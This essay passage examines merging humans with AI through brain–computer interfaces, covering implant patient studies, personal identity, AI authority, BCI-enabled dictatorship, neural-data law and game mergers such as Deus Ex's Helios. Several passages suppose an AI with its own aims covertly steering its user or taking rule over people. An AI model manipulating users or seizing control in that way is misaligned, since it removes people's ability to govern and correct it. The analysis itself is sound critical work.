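A few researchers have treated augmenting human intelligence as a response to AI and tried to work out how far it could go. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares three ways of adding to a brain: an interface with a machine, brain organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells), and a combination of the two. He judges each by how much information it lets a person process, how it might affect their identity and whether their consent remains their own.

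Kitamura's main result concerns the machine interface. Let H be what the unaided brain can process, M what the machine adds, and F the information that has to pass between them for the person to make a decision. Because the brain has to process F, F cannot exceed H, however large M becomes. Kitamura also assumes that only the brain can do the part of the work that makes a decision the person's own. So however much computing the machine does, the person's capacity to consent to what it does is limited. This is close to the bandwidth argument, although he uses no measurements to reach it.

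Kitamura then assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially. At first, the unaided brain can keep up. Once AI passes it, people need some kind of addition. Later, AI also passes the limit of machine interfaces, and only organoids, alone or combined with a machine, are enough. He prefers the combination because it needs less extra tissue, and he assumes that the risk to identity grows with the amount of tissue added.

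The case for organoids is much weaker than the case against relying on interfaces. Kitamura derives unlimited growth by assuming sufficiently advanced engineering and enough resources, and acknowledges that integrating either technology into the human brain remains a challenge for future research. People may also be slow for reasons other than a shortage of neurons, so adding more might not help. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person, and they cannot explain why the brain needs billions of them to reach that rate. Kitamura also assumes that keeping up with AI means being safe from it, so the model leaves out the AI's goals.

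Erler and Müller spend less time on merging. Their chapter is about intellectual augmentation, which for them covers everything from financial advice software to brain implants. They include tools that improve people's results without changing how their brains work, as a calculator gives the right answer without making anyone better at arithmetic. They mention greater integration with AI, for example through interfaces, as one possible response if narrow but superhuman systems threaten to make many human occupations irrelevant. They write that the details of Musk's plan are "much less clear" than his reasons for it.

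Their examples date from around 2020, and they mostly set full superintelligence aside because it did not seem likely in the near term. That is harder to say now. But their proposals for AI advisers may be more useful for safety than anything they write about implants. They suggest a certification process like the ones for human professionals, and they want advisers to justify every recommendation in detail, though they admit this may be technically difficult. People could use such advisers today, with no link to the brain.

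*AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper, comes closest to supporting the technologists who want to keep humans in control. It describes AI as moving from a tool to a social partner and then, partly because of brain–computer interfaces, to a part of the user's own thinking. As a safeguard it proposes co-regulation, in which the person keeps actively setting goals and directing attention while the AI adds computing power. The paper argues that this may reduce the risk of misalignment if people structure it properly. It warns of the opposite, "cognitive surrender", in which people hand their judgement over to the system without thinking about it.

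This is a sensible account of how to work with an AI, but the protection comes from the person's habits, not the interface. People using an ordinary keyboard can already practise co-regulation by checking a chatbot's answers, or surrender by accepting them all. A faster link could make it easier to accept answers unchecked, because copying an answer from a screen at least gives a person a moment to read it.

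### Which would come first?

A working brain–computer interface would still have to arrive in time, which looks unlikely even on its supporters' timelines. Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level before people connect their brains to computers, and Merge Labs speaks of decades. Neuralink's trials took two years to reach 21 patients, and in that time AI companies replaced their leading models several times. They can send an improved model to millions of users in a day, whereas each Neuralink user needs an operation.

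One of the LessWrong commenters expected the opposite, arguing that interfaces might arrive first because chips were improving more slowly and interfaces probably depended less on computing power than the other routes to greater intelligence. This was a reasonable guess in 2014, but AI companies went on to buy enormous numbers of chips.

Kitamura acknowledges that he left the speed of technological progress out of his model, but his equations show why it matters. Suppose the ability of AI doubles every D years, and that a link raises a person's ability from H to some ceiling C. After AI overtakes unaided people, the link keeps its user level for

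D × log₂(C ÷ H) years

If D is two years, the time Zheng and Meister say computing power takes to double, a link that made people ten times as capable would keep them from falling behind AI for less than seven years after AI would otherwise have overtaken them. A link that made them a hundred times as capable would do so for about 13 years. Nobody has shown how a link could do either, and AI may well improve faster than the hardware it runs on. The extra years could be valuable if people used them to solve the problem of objectives, but the link would only delay AI's lead, and the delay would be shorter if the link wasn't ready when AI overtook people.

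The link might also bring that moment forward. Bostrom thought that improving human intelligence could speed up work on AI, and a commenter asked why the diagrams did not show interfaces doing the same, since smarter people would presumably be better AI researchers. The link would therefore make people safer only if it helped those who check AI systems more than those who build them, and nothing in its design would ensure that.

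## What happens to a person's autonomy when a machine is joined to the brain?

People who recommend merging as a way to stay in charge of AI assume that whoever is in charge afterwards will be the same person, still making their own decisions. A brain–computer interface could undermine this even if it were otherwise safe. It could steer a person's thoughts, or change the person so much that somebody else, in effect, takes their place. It could also leave every individual intact while the population as a whole loses the power to govern itself.

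These losses can occur separately. A gambler whose phone keeps drawing him back to an online casino is still the same man, though he may have poor control over what he does. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* criticizes two well-known lists of ethical concerns about neurotechnology for covering privacy, identity, agency, bias and enhancement without treating autonomy as a guiding concept. Autonomy is probably hard to use as a guiding concept partly because the word covers so much.

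### Who is steering?

The most detailed evidence comes from people who lived with an implant that only gave advice. Around 2010, surgeons at three Melbourne hospitals fitted the device, made by the Seattle company NeuroVista, to 15 people whose epilepsy did not respond to medication. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, a unit in the chest sent out the recordings, and software trained on each patient's recordings estimated whether a seizure was coming. A handheld unit then warned the patient, who decided what to do, such as taking medication or getting somewhere safe.

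Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15, five of them in person and one by e-mail.

| Patient | Control over daily life | Sense of self |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Felt more in control | The same person, with more confidence |
| 2 | Had the confidence to do unaccustomed things | Saw the effects as a natural result of the algorithm |
| 3 | Felt no control | Felt different from everyone; became depressed |
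| 4 | Ignored the device | Did not regard it as an integral part |
| 5 | Gained confidence in some respects | Reported nothing |
| 6 | Felt able to do anything | The device "became me" |

Four of the six patients gained a sense of control over ordinary activities. Patient 1 could play cricket, and Patient 6 could bake and take a bath safely. Their thoughts were presumably as much their own as before, and they could act on more of them because they no longer had to fear a seizure at any moment.

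Patient 3 had the opposite experience with the same device. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 New Yorker article, profiles Hannah Galvin, whose history closely matches Patient 3's. Galvin lived for dance as a child, had her first major seizure at 16 and refused for years to treat epilepsy as part of her life. The article reports that she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. The implant predicted them correctly, so its warning light flashed constantly, and she felt as if someone else were inside her head.

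Although the implant gave Patient 3 accurate information and no orders, which could be seen as making her more autonomous, a warning light that is nearly always on leaves a person nothing to decide. Gilbert and colleagues emphasise a different cause, the clash between the device's constant reminders and her picture of herself as someone without epilepsy. They suggest that researchers may turn away volunteers whose illness has already caused them trouble with their self-image. Because the trials are experimental, these volunteers would lose no established treatment, but the researchers would be overriding their wishes to protect their autonomy.

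These first-person reports describe how much control people felt they had. Gilbert and colleagues warn that such reports cannot show whether the feeling is accurate, and that a person may become estranged from themselves without noticing. They consider even Patient 6's belief that nothing could stop her a distorted view of her abilities.

Other users also stop noticing the machine's contribution. *Consent in flux*, a paper on informed consent, describes interviews that Kögel and colleagues conducted with nine people who used brain–computer interfaces. One, Nicole, said that a robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training. Another got cross with themselves when the system carried out a wrong command, assuming that their poor concentration had caused it.

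Anyone would want to experience a robotic arm's movements as their own. The same experience is more worrying when an interface connects a person to an AI with aims of its own, because the user would not feel steered. Galvin disliked her implant, but she never mistook it for herself. The influence of the most seamless interface may therefore be the hardest to detect, and a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that they are in control.

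More recently, *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy* (Gilbert, 2025) reported on a quadriplegic patient who lived in a continuous feedback loop with an implant. The patient also felt empowerment and ownership alongside tensions over autonomy. None of these studies tested an AI that tries to change what its user wants, so they show how people adapt to a helpful device but not how well they would resist a manipulative one.

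### When the maker runs out of money

The New Yorker article also describes Rita Leggett, who received the NeuroVista implant in November 2010, at age 49. She had had epilepsy since birth, and one seizure had broken her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. The implant warned her about 15 minutes before a seizure, which gave her medication time to work, and with it she stopped having seizures. Ten people completed the trial, and the device was remarkably effective for only three of them, including Leggett.

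NeuroVista spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, failed to find more investors and closed in 2013. Nobody would then have been there to help if the battery ran out or a lead broke, so the implant had to come out. Leggett kept it as long as she could. Six years after the operation, she wept when the reporter asked about it, and said, "I miss my device."

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed one patient, evidently Leggett, over six years. They report that she had a greater capacity to act while she had the implant and suffered lasting trauma after losing it. They knew of no earlier report of such a case. They argue that removing the implant deprived her of abilities she had gained from it and may have infringed her rights.

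This is a single case, and leaving an unsupported device in her body could have injured her. But before the operation, Leggett could hardly have known that she would come to regard the implant as part of herself, so her agreement to join the trial is weak evidence that she would accept losing it. Her new independence also depended on the finances of a company on another continent. Someone who merged with a commercial AI would depend on its owner in the same way, but for much more of their thinking.

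Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, ask whether the implant removed from "patient R" was part of her mind. Externalists hold that thinking can extend into things outside the brain, so the surgeons may have removed part of her mind. Internalists hold that the mind is confined to the head, so on their view she lost a very useful instrument. The loss could be grave on either view. Taking away a wheelchair harms its owner, although nobody thinks the wheelchair is part of a mind. Researchers have paid little attention to how removing an implant affects autonomy and identity. A review, *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, found that 12% of the studies it covered considered autonomy when discussing removal, and that only seven studies made identity an integral part of the discussion.

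### Is it still the same person?

Leggett said that she and the device "became one", and Gilbert believes that a new person emerged when Leggett and the device began to work together. But Leggett remembered her childhood, her four children and her seizures, and nobody doubted that she was the same woman who had gone into hospital. Her confidence and her sense of herself had changed, as they might after a religious conversion.

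Implants that stimulate the brain can also upset people's lives. The New Yorker article describes a 2006 French study of patients whose implants had otherwise succeeded. Two years after surgery, 65% had gone through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship, and 64% wanted to leave their careers, although their intellect was unchanged and their anxiety no worse. One said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control. Gilbert suspects that such patients had built their identities and relationships around their illness, so relief from it disturbed both.

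The American philosopher Susan Schneider has a more drastic concern, that a person who merges with AI may cease to exist. In *Artificial You* (2019), excerpted in Nautilus, she describes two ways this could happen. If microchips cannot support consciousness, then replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave a body that behaves like the patient but has no experiences. Even if chips can be conscious, someone who keeps changing may eventually become someone else. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines a person who adds a chip to improve working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and continues adding more. She asks at what point this stops being the person who wanted the improvements.

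The answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Schneider sets out the main theories, including patternism, which many transhumanists hold. Patternists think a person is the pattern of information processing in the brain, whatever material carries it out. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water constantly changes.

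| Theory | Adding an implant to an intact brain | Replacing the brain little by little | Copying the mind into a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patternism | The person survives if the pattern does | The person survives if the pattern does | The copy is the same person |
| Patternism plus a continuous path through space and time | The person survives if the pattern does | The person survives if the pattern does | The copy is somebody else |
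| Brain-based materialism: a person is their body and brain | The person survives | The person ceases to exist | The copy is somebody else |
| No-self view: the self is an illusion | There was never a person to survive | There was never a person to survive | There was never a person to survive |

Schneider draws her main objection to patternism from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android that will live for ever. After the scan, he is horrified to find himself still in the machine and as ill as before. He and the android have the same pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake, but there are two of them and only one Jake. Having the right pattern is therefore not enough. Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time. The man in the scanner meets this condition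 but the android does not, so a customer who wants to live for ever would get only a replacement.

This argument is strong against copying but weaker against merging. Someone who adds chips one at a time to a living brain never has a duplicate, and their path through space and time has no gap. If enough of their memories and character carries over at each step, they remain the same person under the amended theory. Adults also differ enormously from who they were at six, and few people conclude that the child died.

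Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, offered a more radical reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which denies that identity is what people should care about. He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of one brain into two new bodies, each of which wakes up with the original person's memories and character. They cannot both be the original person, because they are two people. Yet if only one half had survived, most people would say that the patient had survived, and it would be strange if the survival of the other half meant that the patient had died. Parfit concluded that what matters is a person's connection to a later person through memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees.

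On Parfit's view, Schneider's question needs no exact answer. No single chip has to kill the person, because the psychological connections can weaken gradually, as they do in an ordinary life. This seems the best reply to her, but it shouldn't reassure everyone who wants to merge. A merged being could remember a person's whole life while taking most of its plans from the AI. Parfit would not call this death, but he would count the lost intentions as part of what matters in survival. Today's implants leave the brain in place, so even a materialist who ties survival to the brain has no reason to think they end anyone's life.

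### May a machine rule people for their own good?

Even if people keep their thoughts and identities, they may live under a ruler they did not choose. In *Deus Ex*, Helios claims it can administer the world better than people can. The most promising defence of such a claim is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

Raz argues that someone has legitimate authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by treating that person's instructions as binding than by relying on your own judgement. For example, a patient has reasons to get well, and a pharmacist who warns her against combining two drugs has this kind of authority. The pharmacist should base the instruction on the patient's interests, and she lets it replace her own weighing of the risks instead of treating it as one opinion among several.

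The pharmacist's instructions have to replace the patient's own judgement. Suppose she would choose a safe combination 80 times out of 100 by herself and 99 times by obeying the pharmacist. If she obeys only when she already agrees, she makes the same choices as she would alone and is still safe only 80 times. To get the benefit, she has to obey even when she thinks the pharmacist is wrong.

The pharmacist has no authority over where the patient lives, or over a colleague who knows as much about drugs. Raz also held that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and choosing whom to marry is a plausible example. A very capable AI could still meet his test across much of government, including tax rates and hospital budgets. An AI that could read people's minds would presumably know more about their reasons than any minister does.

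The democratic objection is that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. David Estlund, an American political philosopher, calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). People reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and a ruler owes them a justification they could accept from their different points of view. Voting also treats citizens' judgements as equal. Under a superior ruler, even a well-governed citizen lacks this equal standing and cannot remove the ruler.

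A follower of Raz can answer that the value of having a say is one of the reasons that apply to people, so an AI that abolished elections would serve them badly by Raz's own test. This is a good reply, but it concedes most of the objection. It also leaves a practical problem. People can check a pharmacist's record against what happens to patients, but if an AI governed everything, they would have no independent record to compare it with.

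Raz's account is harder to apply to a brain interface because it concerns instructions, which a person can understand and disobey. A signal that makes someone want what the ruler wants is not an instruction. Some of a person's reasons also depend on their goals, so a ruler who could change those goals could pass Raz's test by altering people to suit its orders.

### Could an interface make a dictatorship permanent?

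Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, argues that brain–computer interfaces could let a global dictatorship last indefinitely. He treats such a dictatorship as an existential risk, a category that includes losing most of humanity's future potential as well as extinction. The interfaces are a "risk factor" because they would make such a catastrophe more likely without being one themselves.

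Rafferty starts from the vulnerability of dictatorships to internal opponents. Ordinary surveillance records what people do, so a careful official can hide disloyalty for years. An interface that reads the brain might reveal that disloyalty before the official acts on it. Caplan had suggested in 2008 that brain scanning could help dictators stay in power. Rafferty adds that a state could use devices that stimulate the brain to punish forbidden thoughts with pain, induce affection for the leader or prevent citizens from feeling anger at the government.

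He goes too far in claiming that the technology would always detect dissent. Current implants decode attempted movement and speech, mostly from volunteers who help train the software, and an opinion of the government is much harder to identify. His evidence for controlling emotions comes partly from experiments published in 1969 and partly from medical treatments, which produce nothing close to political loyalty. A state that could force surgery on its whole population would already have little to fear from dissenters. The technology might help such a state survive, but it does not explain how one would arise.

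The commercial route that Rafferty describes is more plausible. Companies sell the devices because people want them, and they record brain activity to improve their products. Governments then demand the recordings, as they already do with other data. Non-invasive devices could spread this way long before implants do. Erler and Müller report that some Chinese schools have tried a headband from the company BrainCo that is supposed to measure pupils' attention, and that various industries are interested in monitoring workers' brains. They think coercion is a particular danger in the armed forces, where people have to follow orders.

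Erler and Müller also point out that such headsets might improve attention even if their readings are wrong, because the users know that someone is watching. Political monitoring might likewise silence people who merely believed that it worked. That control would be ugly but probably not permanent, since some dissenters would test the device and find that it failed to detect them. Dictatorships also fall through lost wars, economic collapse and disputes over succession, and reading citizens' minds would not prevent all of these.

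### What the law protects

By late 2026 lawmakers had responded mainly to the threat to privacy. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. In November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Neurodatos*, UNESCO approved the first global ethical framework for neurotechnology. A preparatory report from UNESCO (2021) covers mental integrity, personal identity, autonomy and consent as well as mental privacy. The framework is a recommendation, so governments that ignore it face no penalty.

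In the United States, Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* counted ten states that had drafted laws on neural data and four that had passed them. HeadTopics names the four as Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Colorado's law, the first, took effect in August 2024 and added neural data to the sensitive information protected by the state's privacy act. But neural data falls under a wider category that covers only data a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. The law might therefore not apply to a company that reads customers' moods without trying to identify them.

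California went further in the workplace with Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions. The law exempts tools that ensure safety and some work under federal rules, and the penalty is at most $500 per violation.

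National Law Review's *California Legislature Takes Aim at AI-Powered Mind Reading, But Questions Remain*, written before the signing, notes that the bill does not define "ensure safety". An employer might rely on the safety exception to monitor tired drivers or doctors. The two law-firm summaries also differ on enforcement. National Law Review reports that workers can sue, while Hunton mentions only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

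No general federal privacy law fills the gaps between states. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data only case by case, and that it cannot regulate medical devices, which another agency regulates.

Britain has not settled the question either. Its data regulator commissioned a citizens' jury of 20 people, which reported on 22 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* (2026), the jurors were surprised to learn that brain data does not automatically get the extra protection the law gives to especially sensitive information. They wanted a new legal category for it because people cannot fully control what their brains reveal, and they wanted companies to ask for permission in plain language before collecting any. A 2025 act already lets the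 government extend the list of sensitive data without passing a new law.

Most of these measures limit what companies and employers may read. They would do little against Rafferty's dictator, who could repeal them, and the American state laws do not cover devices that change brain activity. The measures also do not settle what a company owes to someone who depends on its implant. Cassinadri and Ienca call this a regulatory gap, because the duties of sponsors and researchers after a trial remain unclear. A neural-data law might have required NeuroVista to protect Leggett's recordings, but it would not have required anyone to keep her implant working.

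## How do the mergers in the games compare with the real proposals?

A few of the people behind companies that want to link brains to computers have ties to video games. Gabe Newell, who co-founded the game company Valve, has invested in Merge Labs and, according to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell co-founded a neuroscience company in 2019* (2025), co-founded a brain-chip company called Starfish. Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, has named *Deus Ex* as one of his favourite games. There is better evidence that the futurists' ideas influenced the game designers than that the games gave these men their plans.

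### From futurists to designers

Sheldon Pacotti already knew Kurzweil's and Moravec's work when he wrote *Deus Ex*, and Geraci quotes other designers who had done similar reading. Joshua Ortega, who wrote the shooting game *Gears of War 2*, said transhumanist ideas reach games "mostly through fiction and pop culture", and through Kurzweil for people who look further. Mary DeMarle had to research transhumanism when she joined the team behind *Human Revolution*. John Lester, who worked on the virtual world *Second Life*, recalled that everyone at the company had read Kurzweil.

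The designers have little reason to make this up, but they describe a general interest, and none of these remarks concerns a merger ending. Their reading also makes it harder to show that the games influenced technologists. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) both came out before *Deus Ex*. A technologist who wants to merge with a machine may have read the same books, so a resemblance between a company's plan and a game's ending is weak evidence that one produced the other.

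### What Musk has said

In an interview reported in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says Overwatch is amazing*, Musk said games neglect storytelling but called that of the original *Deus Ex* "amazing". Game Rant reports that *Deus Ex* and *Mass Effect 2* were among the seven favourite games he once named. He had already called *Mass Effect 2* "one of the best games ever" in 2014, according to Business Insider's *These are Elon Musk's favorite video games*.

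The list is a poor guide to Musk's views on merging. *Mass Effect 2* has no merger ending, and the two games that offer merger to everyone, *Invisible War* and *Mass Effect 3*, are missing. The list also includes *BioShock*, which is set in a city ruined by genetic enhancement. Musk could enjoy all seven games for their stories without basing his views on them.

Austin Grossman, who co-wrote *Deus Ex*, thinks the game influenced Elon Musk. In PC Gamer's *Deus Ex's influence on Elon Musk 'may be its longest, worst legacy'*, Grossman says it is "creepily in Elon Musk's worldview". He had earlier told The Independent that Musk imagines himself as JC Denton, a plain-spoken man standing up to the elite, although Musk is the one with the power. Musk's own comments give this some support. He once compared himself to the game's hero, according to Game Rant, and during the Covid lockdowns he posted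 tweets connecting public health measures with the plot of *Deus Ex*, in which a billionaire uses a man-made plague to gain power.

This is evidence of how Musk sees himself politically, but it doesn't connect the game to Neuralink. His stated reason for the company, that people will become like house cats beside a superintelligent AI, can be explained without a video game. PC Gamer goes further than Grossman and calls Musk a real-life version of Bob Page. The comparison is polemical but has some basis, because Musk controls both an implant company and an AI company, and his engineers have begun to connect their products. But Page wants to be the only person who merges, while Musk says he wants people in general to have the option.

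### What Newell has said

Games have shaped Newell's interest in the brain. *Valve CEO says BCI tech will allow video games* (Appleby, 2021) reports that Valve was working on open-source software for virtual reality headsets that read brain signals. A game could then detect that a player was bored and become harder. Newell also expected devices to send signals into the brain, producing experiences so vivid that the real world would seem "flat, colourless, blurry". He told the games website IGN that reading from and writing to the brain's movement area is much easier than making someone feel cold, because the immune system takes part in the sense of temperature.

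Some of the games' influence is practical. Valve shared its software with researchers who make artificial limbs, because a game engine already simulates much of what a virtual hand needs, and engineers can revise software faster than a physical prototype. Patients have also used games to practise with their implants. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* describes how Alex, the second person in its trial, was getting better at playing video games with his implant.

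Newell has said much less about AI. According to Road to VR, he told IGN that discussing a merger with it now would be like describing the internet to somebody who had never used it. The story he mentions is the film *The Matrix*, which he thinks misses how strange life with these devices will be. Games gave him money, software and a use for brain–computer interfaces, but nothing in these remarks suggests that he got the idea of merging from a game's ending.

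### The four mergers compared

No company sells a device that merges a person with an AI, so the last column of the table describes the implants that companies are testing on patients, mainly Neuralink's.

| | Helios merger (*Deus Ex*) | ApostleCorp's plan (*Invisible War*) | Synthesis (*Mass Effect 3*) | Company implant in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who merges? | Denton and Helios | Every human being and Helios | All organic and synthetic life | One patient and a computer |
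| Who decides? | Denton, at the AI's request | Alex, for everyone | Shepard, for everyone | The patient, within a trial that regulators have approved |
| What passes across the link? | Denton's understanding; the AI's computing power and network access | Everyone's thoughts and wishes | Both kinds of life take on features of the other | Signals for intended movement or speech |
| What problem should it solve? | Helios lacks human insight | Unequal power, and rulers who ignore what people want | War between organic beings and machines | Paralysis and loss of speech |
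| Who owns it? | Nobody above the merged ruler | Nobody above Helios, though ApostleCorp prepares it | Nobody | A private company makes and supports it |
| Can anyone leave? | The game shows no way out | The game shows no way out | No, the change is in every body | Yes, but removal requires surgery |

The games and the real proposals differ most in the rows on deciding and leaving. According to UCLH (2025), volunteers for Neuralink's British trial must have paralysis or weakness in their arms and legs that makes it hard to use a computer by hand. Doctors screen them and ask for their consent. In the first year they attend at least nine visits and about three hours of research sessions a week, unless doctors deactivate or remove the implant. Three more years of check-ups follow, so a patient has years to change their mind. Denton has until the end of his last mission to make up his mind, while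 Tong and Everett argue for their own plans. The people Alex and Shepard enrol have no time to decide.

### One decision or many small ones

In the games, merging happens all at once. The player joins the human race to an AI in *Invisible War* by talking with JC Denton and then using the Helios uplink machine, according to GameBanshee's instructions for the ending. Merge Labs would start with patients. Its co-founder Mikhail Shapiro told Core Memory that he eventually wants a device "usable by as many people as possible", which would presumably reach them one customer at a time.

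Newell expects brain–computer interfaces to spread the way mobile phones did, as people hear about others' good experiences. "Nobody makes people use a phone," he told Appleby, and each person will weigh up the features and the price. No law requires anyone to buy a phone, but a person without one now has trouble with banks, employers and friends. Someone whose colleagues all had a brain interface would be under similar pressure. They would have more choice than the people Alex decides for, but less than Newell suggests.

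A single irreversible decision is therefore a misleading picture of how people would come to merge. Its one advantage is that Denton has to consider the whole bargain at once, which customers who accept one convenient feature after another may never do.

If a gradual merge has already begun with phones and chatbots, as Altman believes, a scene with a minor character in *Invisible War* shows it better than the uplink on Liberty Island does. In the early script that The Cutting Room Floor reproduces, a man named Bud Puckett visits a nightclub and tells a hologram of NG Resonance, a pop star, about a bad date. He knows he is talking to software, and it replies, "We'll have more fun if you pretend I'm NG." Bud has no implant and nobody has asked him to merge, but he keeps returning because he is lonely and the program remembers him.

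The endings also treat the AI's character as settled. A player decides whether Helios is trustworthy, and the game ends before Helios can change. A commercial link would connect people to software that companies keep replacing. OpenAI expects interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent, adapt to individuals" and work with weak signals. A person might trust the system when they buy it, then find that it interprets them differently after an update. But a company can repair a fault, whereas Denton spent most of twenty years in something like a coma because his merger with Helios went wrong.

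Software that interprets intent also influences what the user ends up saying. A patient can correct a wrong word on a screen, but a mistaken guess about what they want would be harder to correct, especially if they had not yet made up their mind.

### Judgement for the machine, speed for the human

Helios can already process the world's communications, and it asks Denton for the human insight it lacks. Musk and Buterin, by contrast, assume that humans have worthwhile aims and worry that people are too slow to pursue them beside an AI.

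Thinking faster helps a person pursue whatever aims they have. In *Deus Ex*, for example, Page would be more dangerous if he could think faster. A company that sells faster brain–computer links will sell them to people like Page as well as people like Denton, and it has no equivalent of Helios to turn the wrong candidate away.

Giving judgement to a machine also needs much less bandwidth than keeping up with one, since a person can express a moral objection in a sentence. But Denton would still be too slow to supervise Helios closely. In laboratory tests, people choose between signals at about 5 bits per second, and a yes or no is one bit. If he did nothing for 16 hours a day except approve or reject decisions, he could give at most

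5 × 60 × 60 × 16 = 288,000 answers a day.

With today's population of roughly eight billion, that is one answer a day for every 28,000 people, with a fifth of a second to consider each answer. Denton could lay down general rules, or Helios could learn how he judges and decide without asking him. Either way, most of the decisions would come from the AI's version of his judgement.

The Helios merger helps most in thinking about real AI by presenting alignment as the problem of getting human judgement into a machine that acts too quickly and too often for anyone to check. But it misleadingly makes a physical merger look like the way to do this, when a machine could learn what people value from typed conversations with many people instead of one.

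### Control, identity and self-government

The four cases come out differently on personal control, identity and self-government.

Denton's control over his own mind is uncertain. PC Gamer lists the AI's unknown motives among the drawbacks and asks "how much control will it give you?" His identity may survive in part, if the merged ruler keeps his memories and enough of his intentions. Everyone else remains who they were but loses self-government, because the new ruler controls everything connected to the network and hears everything anyone says. The same could happen in reality even if the link worked perfectly for its owners, since a few people with very capable AIs could keep their own minds intact and still dominate everyone without one. But the game has only one merged person, so it leaves out the competition between many merged people that a commercial product would probably create.

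ApostleCorp's plan does better on self-government, in principle, because everyone's wishes count. The fan wiki Tropedia says that Denton and Helios promise the "first true democracy" and that players still argue over whether Helios delivers it or takes total control. Deus Ex: Machine God's *Voice acting* page introduces a fan-made story in which Denton and Helios intend to unify humanity through "mandatory nanite infusion", and the player sets out to sabotage their "authoritarian design".

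The fans who made that story seem closer to the truth. People who cannot hide their thoughts from their ruler cannot plan to replace it, so the loss of private control undermines the democracy as well. Identity is also at risk if the shared consciousness blurs the boundaries between people. In the early script, an ApostleCorp scientist defends the group's secrecy for the sake of "the billions of people who will be affected by our research", but such secrecy is at odds with preparing a democracy.

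Merge Labs does not plan to pool people's thoughts, as the merger in *Invisible War* does. But it hopes to reach as many people as possible, which would address one of the same worries, that a small enhanced class will rule the rest. The game is a useful warning that equal access to a link would not give users as much power as whoever runs it. It is less useful as a forecast because it assumes a device can read a person's wishes completely, which today's implants are far from doing.

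Synthesis preserves people's identity and autonomy surprisingly well after the merger. In the Extended Cut, the survivors seem to keep their memories, friendships and separate minds, and no merged ruler governs them. The main identity lost is Shepard's. The great loss of autonomy comes at the start, when Shepard changes everybody's body without asking.

No company could do that to everyone at once. The nearest real counterpart is the gene therapy that Merge Labs would probably need to alter customers' neurons so that ultrasound could read them better. Customers would have agreed to it, and it would change only the brain. But switching off the device might not undo the change to the cells, so the warning about irreversible changes applies here too.

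The company implant is the only one of the four that clearly increases a person's control. Neuralink says it wants to help people with quadriplegia "restore their autonomy". Noland Arbaugh, its first participant, called his new abilities "a luxury overload" because he had gone eight years without them (Neuralink, 2024). He had no reason to fear becoming someone else, and a few dozen patients do not threaten anyone's power to vote. Denton and Shepard are already stronger than everyone around them, so the games leave out the people who would benefit most from a partial link.

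The risks to identity could be greater for healthy customers, and Newell describes them more frankly than most people in the business. "Where it gets weird," he told Appleby, "is when who you are becomes editable through a BCI." His first example is harmless, an app that gives users as much sleep as they ask for, but he also expects people to reduce or remove feelings they don't want. They would then have to judge the result with the edited mind. Someone who had removed their anxiety about the device, for instance, would probably think the device was fine. The same problem applies to the merged people of *Mass Effect 3*, although a customer would at least have chosen the first edit.

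Outsiders could also take control of a customer through the device, a danger that the merger endings leave out. Newell says these systems are no less vulnerable to viruses than other computers, and he imagines people remembering the time "Bob got hacked by the Russian malware" and ran naked through the forests. He thinks one such failure would put buyers off, which gives companies a reason for caution that Helios lacks. That reason weakens as customers come to depend on the product.
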